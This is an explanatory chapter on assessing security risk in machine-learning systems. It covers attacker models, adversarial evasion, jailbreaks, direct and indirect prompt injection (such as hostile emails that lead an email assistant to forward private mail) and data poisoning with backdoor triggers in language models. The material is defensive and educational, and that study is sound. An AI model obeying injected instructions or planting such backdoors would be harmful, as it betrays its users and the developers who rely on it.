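# Assessing Security Risk in Machine-Learning Systems

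## What security risk means for a system that learns from data

A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. To build a spam filter, engineers collect messages that people have already marked as junk or genuine, and a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the filter sorts those messages correctly. Machine-learning systems now read medical scans, steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language, and some people have reason to make them fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first attacks on training data to those against programs that learned to recognise computer worms (2006) and against spam filters (2008). It counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject from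 2021 to July 2024.

Assessing a system's security risk means estimating how likely someone is to do harm by attacking it and how severe that harm would be. Engineers assessed ordinary software this way long before learned systems became common. Most of their vocabulary also applies to learned systems, but a good part of their method does not, for reasons that are easier to see with a concrete example.

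### Two imagined systems

A shopping site has four thousand reviews of a popular kettle and room for ten on the first page. A model gives each review a score between 0 and 1 that predicts how useful shoppers will find it, based on the text, the star rating and the age of the reviewer's account. The site shows the reviews in order of score, and sellers have an interest in that order. Shoppers can mark a review as "helpful", and every week the site retrains the model on its latest reviews, using those votes as the measure of a good review.

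An office worker uses an email assistant built on a large language model, a program that continues a text one fragment at a time. One company trained the model, and another built the assistant. The assistant reads and summarises incoming mail, searches old mail for answers, drafts replies and can send them without asking her. Anyone who knows her address can send text that the model will read.

### The basic terms

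An *asset* is anything of value to a person or an organisation. NIST's glossary entry for the term lists data, reputation and the ability to perform a function alongside hardware. The shop's assets therefore include the model itself, which cost money to make, and shoppers' trust in the reviews. The office worker's assets include the contents of her mailbox and the power to send mail in her name, which an assessor who lists only databases and servers will miss.

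A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger. NIST's glossary entry repeatedly uses both verbs. A *threat* is a circumstance or event that could do harm through the system. It may come from a hostile person, a careless employee, a failed disk or a flood.

An *attack* is deliberate. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the word for attempts to gain unauthorised access and for attempts to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. The second kind matters more for learned systems, because a seller can post a fake review from her own account without gaining any unauthorised access. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for its own security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) noted that many attacks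 on machine learning begin with legitimate access to a model.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) treats *risk* as a combination of *likelihood* and *severity*. Likelihood combines two estimates: the chance that somebody starts an attack within a stated period, such as six months, and the chance that the attack does harm once started. Severity, which NIST calls impact, is the size of the harm. Some seller will almost certainly try to push a fake review within six months, and each success costs a few shoppers the price of a bad kettle. An attack on the email assistant may be rarer, but a single success could expose a firm's contracts. NIST does not prescribe one way to combine likelihood and severity.

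Security engineers also sort harm by the property that an attack violates, and there are traditionally three.

- *Integrity* fails when the system serves the attacker's purpose instead of its own. A fake review tops the page, or the assistant sends a message that its owner never wanted.
- *Availability* fails when other people cannot get timely and reliable service. An attacker might send inputs that take far more computation than usual, or fill the training data with so much rubbish that the ranking becomes useless to everybody.
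- *Confidentiality* fails when restricted information gets out, such as the worker's mail or the shop's model.

Following usage in the field, Vassilev and colleagues use *privacy* instead of *confidentiality* to cover both theft of a model's parameters and leaks about the people in its training data. The change has some substance, because a company can keep its training data encrypted throughout training and still deploy a model whose answers reveal part of that data. For generative systems they add a separate attacker goal, misuse, in which a user gets around the limits the system's owner has put on its output.

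### How a model is made and used

The ranker is an example of *predictive AI*, a system that outputs a label, a score or a ranking. To build it, the shop first gathers, say, half a million past reviews. Each review, x, comes with a target, y, the share of shoppers who pressed "helpful". The model is a formula, f(x; w), that turns a review into a score using a long list of adjustable numbers, w, called parameters or weights.

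At the start the weights are random and so are the scores. The training program feeds in a review, measures the gap between the score and the target (the *loss*), and nudges every weight a little in the direction that narrows the gap. It does this for all the reviews, usually many times over. In symbols, it looks for the w that makes

(1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

as small as it can, where n is the number of examples. The team then checks the result on reviews that it kept out of training, copies the weights to the shop's servers, and stops adjusting them. This is *deployment*. From then on the shop *queries* the model: a new review goes in, a score comes out, and w stays put until next week's training run.

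The parts of the formula roughly correspond to the places an attacker can reach. An attacker may be able to alter the examples xᵢ, the targets yᵢ (by voting), the weights w directly, or the code that does the minimising. After deployment, the attacker can choose a new x, or study the outputs to learn something about w and the examples used to train it.

*Generative AI* produces text, images or actions, and is built in more stages. The developer first trains a large model to predict the next fragment of text, or *token*, on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the open internet. The target for each example is the token that came next, so nobody has to label the data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. The developer then trains the model on a much smaller set of good answers written by people, and after that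 on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These later stages teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

At this point the model often passes to another organisation. The email assistant's maker connects the model to the mailbox and adds a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that goes in front of every request. At each step the surrounding software combines the standing instructions, the worker's request and the relevant mail, and sends them to the model as text. When the model outputs a command to search or to send, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. A generative system that uses tools over several steps in this way is an *agent*. No single organisation sees the whole chain, and usually none controls all of the training data, since large collections are often lists of links to other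 people's servers.

The two kinds of system are distinguished by their output, so a developer can use the same model in either. Language models can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a text is favourable. If the shop replaced its ranker with a language model and used its score, shoppers would notice little. But the shop's assessor would have to consider a new risk, because a review could contain instructions to the model.

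### Where ordinary assessment fits badly

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say it is widely recognised that risk-analysis frameworks designed for company software and networks are no longer very suitable for machine-learning systems. They use this claim to motivate a new framework but present it as common opinion, so it still needs supporting reasons.

Suppose a model gives a high score to every review that mentions a child's birthday, whatever else the review says. The code works as intended, but the combined values of perhaps a million weights produce the fault, and no single weight is wrong. One definition in NIST's glossary describes a vulnerability as an error, flaw or mistake in software, which a public catalogue can list as a separate item, but the birthday weakness doesn't fit into such a catalogue. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to check a model's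 weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software.

Repeating a test may not give the same result. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same email can produce different behaviour each time. If a hostile message makes the assistant forward private mail in one run out of a hundred, a tester who tries it once will nearly always miss the problem. Even after a hundred independent runs, the chance of missing it is 37% (0.99^100). The ranker is more consistent because fixed weights will ordinarily give the same review the same score, but retraining can change that score.

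Repairing a system that learns from data is also awkward. In ordinary software, a programmer changes the faulty line, runs the tests and releases the fix. The shop's team can add the birthday reviews to the training data with low targets and train again, but that changes all the weights at once. It may correct the scores of reviews about birthdays but not those about weddings, or lower the scores of honest reviews that nobody had complained about. More general defences have drawbacks too. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems that developers optimise for resistance to attack may lose accuracy and fairness. They also contrast machine learning with cryptography, which often relies on algorithms with formal proofs of security under stated conditions. Common machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs, and developers mostly adopt a defence because it appears to work.

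Security engineers usually draw a trust boundary around the parts of a system that outsiders cannot touch. Marshall and colleagues told Microsoft's reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and whoever supplies it, and to ask: "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" That assumption is reasonable for the review ranker, because every shopper with an account helps to write next week's training set.

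Conventional security still matters for machine-learning systems. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can replace the weights without any knowledge of machine learning, which is why Marshall and colleagues put conventional protections first. NIST's general definitions also still apply, since a weakness in "implementation" can be a weakness in learned weights. But the assessor can no longer find, confirm and fix that weakness in the usual way.

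### Attack, accident and AI as a weapon

The same harmful outcome can have different causes. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could result from a flood of hostile traffic, sabotage by an administrator, an administrator's honest mistake or a hardware fault. The cause is even harder to identify in learned systems because they routinely make mistakes even when no one attacks them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their subject. This distinction is useful to a security assessor because accidents and attacks need different estimates of likelihood.

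Suppose the ranker badly misjudges one review in a hundred. If nobody is trying to fool it, about one review in a hundred ends up in the wrong place, and last year's record is a fair guide to next year. But a seller with a fake review will rewrite it until the ranker misjudges it, then post that version a hundred times. We can infer from the 1% error rate that such wording exists, but very little about how often she will find it. NIST therefore bases the likelihood of accidents on historical evidence and other data, and the likelihood of attacks on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. Unlike floods, attackers also react to safeguards. They may wait, pick a weaker target, spend more or change method, which NIST calls threat shifting.

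The other distinction is between attacking an AI system and attacking with one. NIST's preliminary draft *Cyber AI Profile*, open for comment until January 2026, has separate headings for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. A criminal who has a chatbot write convincing fraud letters is attacking with AI, and the chatbot may be working exactly as designed. The two kinds of attack overlap when the developer has trained the chatbot to refuse such requests and the criminal finds a prompt that gets around the refusal. That prompt, called a *jailbreak*, is an attack on the system because it breaks a restriction the developer set. The fraud that follows harms other people. An assessor needs to count both the jailbreak and the fraud, because the harm from the fraud largely determines how severe the jailbreak is.

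### The attacker model

We can judge whether the ranker is secure only against a specified attacker. An *attacker model*, which many researchers call a *threat model*, states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget.

The attacker's *goal* determines which of the properties above the attack threatens. The attacker might want to get one fake review onto the first page, make the whole ranking worthless, or copy the model. A defense against one of these may not help against another.

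*Access* is what the attacker can reach, and when. During training, this might be some of the examples (with or without their targets), the weights or the source code. When the system is in use, it might be only the input, or the ability to send queries and see answers. With generative systems, an attacker may also be able to edit a document or web page that the model will later read for somebody else, which Vassilev and colleagues call resource control. A stranger who emails the office worker has this kind of access without needing an account with the assistant's maker.

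Attacks vary in the attacker's *knowledge* of the system. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries through the ordinary interface. *Grey-box* attacks fall in between. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or have data similar to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box assumptions as very strong, but they defend white-box testing because it shows how a system and its defences perform in the worst case. Their definition of white-box attacks includes *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to beat it.

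The *query budget* is how many attempts an attacker can make before they run out of money or patience, or the defender stops tolerating them. Marshall and colleagues recommend a minimum delay between calls to a model, which slows down anyone working by trial and error. How much each query reveals also matters. They advise security reviewers to check whether a model returns its raw confidence scores. The shop reveals less by showing only the order of reviews, so a seller who changes a word may see no change in the ranking.

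These parts affect one another. An attacker who starts with no knowledge can use queries to copy the model, which Vassilev and colleagues note is often a step towards stronger attacks that need white-box or grey-box knowledge. With a good copy, the attacker can do the rest of the search on a private machine, with no delays between calls and no traffic for the defender to notice. A cap on queries therefore defends against only some attackers.

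### One ranker, five attackers

Suppose that before launch the shop hires a tester who knows nothing about the model. She posts 200 fake kettle reviews, each from an ordinary account, and can rewrite each one up to ten times while watching its position. None reaches the first page, and the manager wants to record that the ranker is secure.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
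| A lone seller | One fake review on the first page | Posts reviews | None | A dozen or so |
| A review agency | The same, for many clients | Posts from thousands of accounts | What it learns by trying | Hundreds of thousands |
| A patient agency | The same, over several months | Posts reviews and votes them "helpful" | None needed | Few, but sustained |
| A former employee | The same | Posts reviews; holds a copy of the weights | Complete | Unlimited, on her own computer |
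| A rival shop | A copy of the ranker | Reads the order of reviews | None at first | As many page views as it likes |

The test is good evidence about the risk from the lone seller, because she can do about what the tester did. It is weak evidence about the risk from the review agency. The tester made at most 2,000 attempts, and the agency can make a hundred times as many and reuse whatever works.

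The manager learns almost nothing about the patient agency from the test. The agency's accounts vote for its own fake reviews, the votes become targets in the weekly training run, and after some months the ranker may have learned to prefer reviews of that kind. The tester examined one fixed set of weights, but the agency influences the next set. The former employee can search at home for wording that scores well and then post a single review, so a limit of ten rewrites doesn't constrain her. The rival shop never posts a fake review. All five attackers face the same model with the same weights. The manager could truthfully record that the ranker resisted a black-box attacker who had one account per review, ten attempts at each review and no influence on training.

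The email assistant needs its own version of this exercise. Even the least equipped attacker on the list, a stranger who has no account and no knowledge of the model but can send an email, is a serious threat. Vassilev and colleagues describe work showing that a model inside an email program could be prompted to forward messages to an attacker's inbox. They also describe how a hostile message could tell such a model to send copies of that message to everyone in the owner's contacts. The stranger's chance of success depends mostly on the model, while the amount of harm depends on what the assistant's maker lets the model do. If the maker requires the worker to approve every outgoing message, the hostile email may sway the model just as often, but whatever the model writes will stay in a drafts folder until she looks at it.

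## Attacks through the input: evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A model still has weaknesses after its weights are fixed, and an attacker can look for them without touching the shop's servers or training data. *Evasion* means altering an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. A seller does this by hand when they reword a fake review until the ranker puts it on the first page. Vassilev and colleagues date early examples on spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found how to automate the search for such alterations, using the same mathematics that trains a model.

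### Training in reverse

Suppose the shop lets reviewers attach pictures, and a second model blocks those that are really advertisements. Training this filter meant changing its weights to make the loss small on a fixed set of pictures. An advertiser trying to get past it instead keeps the weights fixed and changes her picture to make the loss large. Her changes are limited because the picture must still work as an advertisement. S denotes the set of changes she can make, and δ denotes any one of them. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a *targeted* attack must produce a particular wrong answer.

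Ordinary risk is the average loss, written E, over the inputs that the system normally meets:

E[ loss( f(x; w), y ) ]

*Adversarial risk* replaces the loss on each input with the worst loss that the attacker can cause by changing that input:

E[ max over δ in S of loss( f(x + δ; w), y ) ]

Adversarial risk takes the maximum for each picture separately, then averages over all the pictures. A model can therefore have low adversarial risk and still fail badly on a few inputs. For this reason, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) treats adversarial risk as a stand-in for the true worst case.

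Suppose a filter takes pictures with three pixels, whose brightnesses x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each between 0 and 1. It blocks any picture whose score, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction. She lowers the score most by darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second, each by 0.1, which reduces it by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. Here are four advertisements the filter should block.

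| Advertisement | Pixels | Score | Score after the worst permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Each advertisement that gets through counts as a loss of 1, and each one blocked counts as 0. The filter misses D even without an attack, so its ordinary risk on these four advertisements is 1/4. The attacker can also get C through, so the filter's adversarial risk is 2/4.

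The attack is modest with three pixels, but it gets stronger as inputs get larger. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If a filter gave each number a weight of size 1, and the attacker moved each by about 0.03 in the harmful direction, the score would shift by about 96. Random speckle of the same strength would mostly cancel out, shifting the score by about 2. A tester who checks the filter with noisy pictures can therefore miss this weakness.

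Real networks do more than add up weighted pixels, so the attacker finds the harmful direction step by step. She computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats. This method requires the model's weights. Without them, she can estimate the direction from the model's confidence scores, or even from its decisions alone. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

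An attacker may need far fewer queries if she searches for a working input on her own model for the same task and sends only the result to the real system. The attack often works there too, which researchers call *transfer*. This happens partly because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers got past the email protection sold by the security company Proofpoint after training a shadow model and studying it.

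Keeping the weights secret is therefore a limited defence. A failed transfer attack is poor evidence that a model is safe, because the substitute may have had different weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to transferred attacks, although a direct attack could fool it on every picture.

### Robust accuracy

If the loss counts mistakes, 1 minus the adversarial risk is the model's *robust accuracy*. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines it as the share of test images for which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. On the four advertisements, the toy filter has an ordinary accuracy of 75% and a robust accuracy of 50%.

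Testers can't check every permitted change to a picture on a real model. If each of 3,072 colour values can move up to eight steps either way, a single picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² versions. Testers instead run strong attacks and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might make the model misclassify some of those, so the measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true value. Ordinary accuracy doesn't have this problem, since a fair sample of test pictures gives an unbiased estimate.

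Researchers usually compare results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its best-known benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. In April 2026 the top model had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A normally trained network had an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best listed robust accuracy was 42.66%.

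The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses *adversarial training*, in which the training program attacks each picture and then adjusts the weights using the attacked version and its correct label. A 2018 entry that used the same idea scored 44.04%. Much of the later gain came from larger networks and more data, including 300 million synthetic pictures for the current leader.

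The second model on the list scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but a stronger attack lowers this upper bound to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the AutoAttack figure and names this model the most robust.

A score of 100% may not be a sensible goal. In what they call a small-scale study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their model, and estimated that humans would get about 90% of attacked pictures right. The other 10% no longer matched their labels, so S included some changes that altered the correct answer. The team also estimated that current methods would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. These estimates extrapolate a long way from much smaller training runs, but they suggest that scale alone won't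 close the gap soon.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. For a normally trained network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one kind of object vary in only ten or twenty. The region that the network labels "cat" therefore extends in nearly every direction through the space of possible pictures, and a photograph of a dog is never far from it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when this region had fewer dimensions. This correlation supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as that networks rely on features that predict the class but that people don't use.

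Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared robust models with normally trained ones of the same design and found that the robust ones were less accurate on these pictures by 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. If the shop's filter handles 10,000 unaltered pictures a day, a loss of 4 points means 400 more wrong decisions a day, even if no one attacks it.

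### What real attackers may change

Researchers usually set S to a small pixel distance because it is easy to define and search. Few attackers face that limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they must preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture or add a border, since paying viewers only care about the fight. A person on a watchlist trying to pass a guarded entrance can wear any disguise that looks like an ordinary face. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found no compelling example.

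The mismatch can make a test too easy or too hard. It is too easy when the attacker can make changes that S excludes. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but for most pictures it is a large change by any of the usual pixel measures, so robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't show whether a model withstands it. An attacker who can edit a file freely can usually make small pixel changes too. A model that fails the test with small pixel changes is therefore vulnerable to her if she has the skill, but one that passes may still be fooled by a crop.

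The test is too hard when it assumes skills that attackers don't have or don't use. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake pages that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages it had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. Attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation common in the research literature. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever computing gradients, the step-by-step directions described above.

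This evidence comes only from attacks that somebody noticed, so it is likely to undercount careful attackers. Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who tries random changes and keeps the best one, which is the same search with less precise guidance. An assessor should base S on the attacker model and include simple tricks before sophisticated ones.

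### Attacks on physical objects

In the physical world, the attacker no longer controls each pixel. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or identify him as someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. S is now a patch of a real object, which may be as conspicuous as the attacker is willing to make it. But a single design has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light and through an imperfect camera.

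The attacker can allow for this by looking for the design that does best on average over many views. If t stands for one way in which a scene can reach the camera, she looks for

max over δ in S of E over t [ loss( f( t(x + δ); w), y ) ]

Researchers call this method *expectation over transformation*. The attacker maximizes the average because she must choose the sticker before she knows which car will pass and from which side.

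Gilmer and colleagues doubt that many people would bother with the sticker attack. Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to make cars safe when a sign is missing. If a car can handle that, the sticker attack does little harm, however often it fools the classifier. Otherwise, a more robust classifier would still leave the car unsafe around missing signs.

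The changes an attacker can make depend on the type of input. A malicious program must still run after the attacker has altered it, and altered text must keep its meaning. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods designed for images, when applied directly to network traffic, tend to produce examples that could not occur as real traffic.

### Three attacks on language models

The email assistant takes text, and for someone typing to it, S is nearly every text within its length limit. The harder part of the formula is now y, because a request has many acceptable replies, whereas a picture either is or isn't an advertisement. An assessor can therefore recognise a wrong output only by asking whose rule it breaks. The answer, together with who wrote the hostile text, distinguishes three attacks that people often confuse.

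| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Whose rule or wish it defeats | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The model developer's | People outside the conversation, and the developer's reputation |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The application maker's | The business that runs the application, or its other customers |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user's | The user, and people who trust her |

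The criminal who gets a chatbot to write fraud letters against its developer's rules has carried out a *jailbreak*. If the shop tells its customer-service assistant to limit refunds to £50, and a customer words his complaint so that the assistant promises him £500, that is *direct prompt injection*. The model's developer has no rule about refunds, and the victim is the shop. In *indirect prompt injection*, the hostile instructions are in content that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email from a stranger to the office worker. She has typed nothing unusual and may never see the email.

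These differences affect how likely an attack is judged to be. A company can limit the queries of a customer who attacks its assistant, or close the customer's account. It can't do this to a stranger who plants text in an email the assistant reads. The stranger may get no reply to learn from, but can send the same message to a million people.

Sources use these names less consistently than the table suggests. Vassilev and colleagues' index of attacks on generative AI lists prompt injection under misuse and under harm to availability, integrity and privacy. It lists indirect prompt injection under only the last three, which fits an attack whose victim is the user. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* introduces prompt injection as a confusion between developers' prompts and users' inputs, which is the direct form, but the main example in the official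 warning behind the article is of the indirect form. Anyone who reads that a product "resists prompt injection" should find out which form its makers tested.

### Why instructions and data mix

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave that warning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) because he kept meeting security professionals who thought they already understood the problem.

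Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer builds each command by pasting in a visitor's text, a search for "kettle" becomes a command to find kettles. If a visitor types valid SQL instead, the database may carry it out, letting the visitor read or change other people's records. This is called SQL injection, and a *parameterised query* reliably prevents it. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine has already fixed what the command does, so it uses the text only as a value to look up.

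Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, but a language model has no separate place for data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system gives a language model an instruction to score CVs, followed by each candidate's CV, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in his. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and computes which token is likely to come next, and every token in the sequence can affect the result. Labelling the CV as data does not separate it from the instruction, because the label is just more text in that sequence.

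Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark outside content more clearly, or run a detector over that content first. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but he is wary of filters that block known hostile phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. In his view, all these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

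His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, and his wording reflects that. It also applies only to the model. The software around the model is ordinary code and can enforce firm limits. If the email assistant's program has no function for sending mail, no wording in an email can make it send any.

David C asks designers to think of a language model as a *confused deputy*, the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on his behalf. Programmers can fix a classic confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with the model's tools. He also repeats a rule that two developers arrived at in an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose material it is processing. For example, while an email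 assistant is processing a stranger's message, it should have no more access to the user's old mail than the stranger has.

The rule forbids something people want: an assistant that reads an incoming question, looks up the answer in old mail and replies. Developers who build one anyway have to accept some remaining risk. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of the 1990s and 2000s, when websites widely adopted SQL before most of them had dealt with injection, and about a decade of break-ins followed.

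### Hard cases

Suppose the office worker finds her assistant's replies too stiff and persuades it to drop the formal style its maker prescribed. By the table, this is direct prompt injection because she has overridden the maker's instructions, but it has no obvious victim. If she had written the standing instructions herself, she would only be changing her mind. If her employer had set the assistant to keep contracts inside the firm, the same kind of persuasion could do real damage. The assessor therefore has to ask who had the authority to set the rule and whom it protects. A jailbreak is simpler to define, because getting around the developer's prohibition is enough. A novelist who gets a chatbot to write a villain's speech it had refused to write has jailbroken it, but the severity is close to zero.

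Web pages that address the model directly are harder to judge. A recipe site might openly ask AI systems to link to the latest version of a recipe, while a kettle maker might hide a request that shopping assistants rank its kettle first. In both cases, a third party has put instructions where a model will read them while working for a user, and a model that obeys either has the same weakness. The recipe site's request probably does the user no harm, and she might well agree to it, but the kettle maker's request works against her, and the fact that it is hidden suggests the maker knows this.

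A kettle maker might hide no instructions in its text and openly claim that its kettle is the best for every household. A shopper would discount this advertising, but it might sway a language model as much as an instruction would. Language models have no boundary between information and instructions, so an assessor who wants to count prompt injections has to decide what qualifies. One workable criterion is whether the text makes the assistant depart from what the user asked for.

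A prompt injection can be indirect even when the planted instructions reach the model in the user's own prompt. If the office worker copies a paragraph containing such instructions from a web page into her request, the attack is still indirect, because a third party wrote the instructions and she is the victim.

Suppose a shopper writes an honest review, misspells "kettle", and the ranker drops the review to the bottom. This is not evasion under the definition Gilmer and colleagues use, in which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has *intentionally* designed to cause a mistake. The formula for adversarial risk, however, has no term for intent. If S allows one changed letter, the maximum covers that misspelling whoever typed it. If a seller notices this and starts posting praise of a rival's kettle with the same misspelling so that the good reviews sink, that is an attack,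 even though the input and the weakness are the same as before.

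## Attacks on training data and the supply chain: poisoning and backdoors

Evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection exploit weaknesses that a model already has, but an attacker who can alter the training data or the weights can add new ones. *Poisoning* means corrupting the data or weights so that the trained model misbehaves, as the patient review agency did with its "helpful" votes.

### What the attacker wants, and what she can touch

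*Availability poisoning* makes a model worse for all its users. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters, in which the attacker sent spam containing long runs of words from genuine mail. Filters trained on that spam learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate messages. The victim usually notices this kind of attack because accuracy falls.

*Targeted poisoning* changes the output on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, such as the reviews of one rival's kettle. *Backdoor poisoning* makes the model misbehave on any input that contains a *trigger* the attacker picked. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels to a class the researchers chose. The classifier then assigned that class to any picture with the patch. A backdoor is often more severe because the attacker can decide years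 later which inputs to use it on.

In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker supplies training examples but somebody else labels them. For example, she might upload a malicious program to a shared database, where antivirus tools decide what to call it. She may have any of the goals above. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors where the attacker also controls the labels. This limit on her access hardly matters for language models trained on web text, because whoever writes a page also writes the next tokens that serve as labels.

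An attacker who holds the weights can change them directly instead of tampering with the training data. This is one form of what Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning.

| Who | What they control | What they could plant | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributor to web data | Text on pages that a developer may collect | Backdoors and targeted changes | They don't know which pages the developer will keep, or how later training will go |
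| A labelling firm | Labels, or judgements of which answer is better | Any kind of poisoning, in the data it handles | The customer may check a sample of its work |
| A publisher of open models, whose weights anyone can download | The whole training process and the finished weights | Any kind, including direct tampering | The model must work well enough for people to use it |

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list all involve systems that, like the review ranker, kept learning from the public. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day of conversation with Twitter users, and attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

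### Percentages and counts

Research on poisoning during pretraining used to assume that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

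They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

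The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the *perplexity* of each model's output, which is roughly how improbable the text is. Text was visibly damaged at an increase of 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at all sizes.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each training set gives the poisoned share:

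| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

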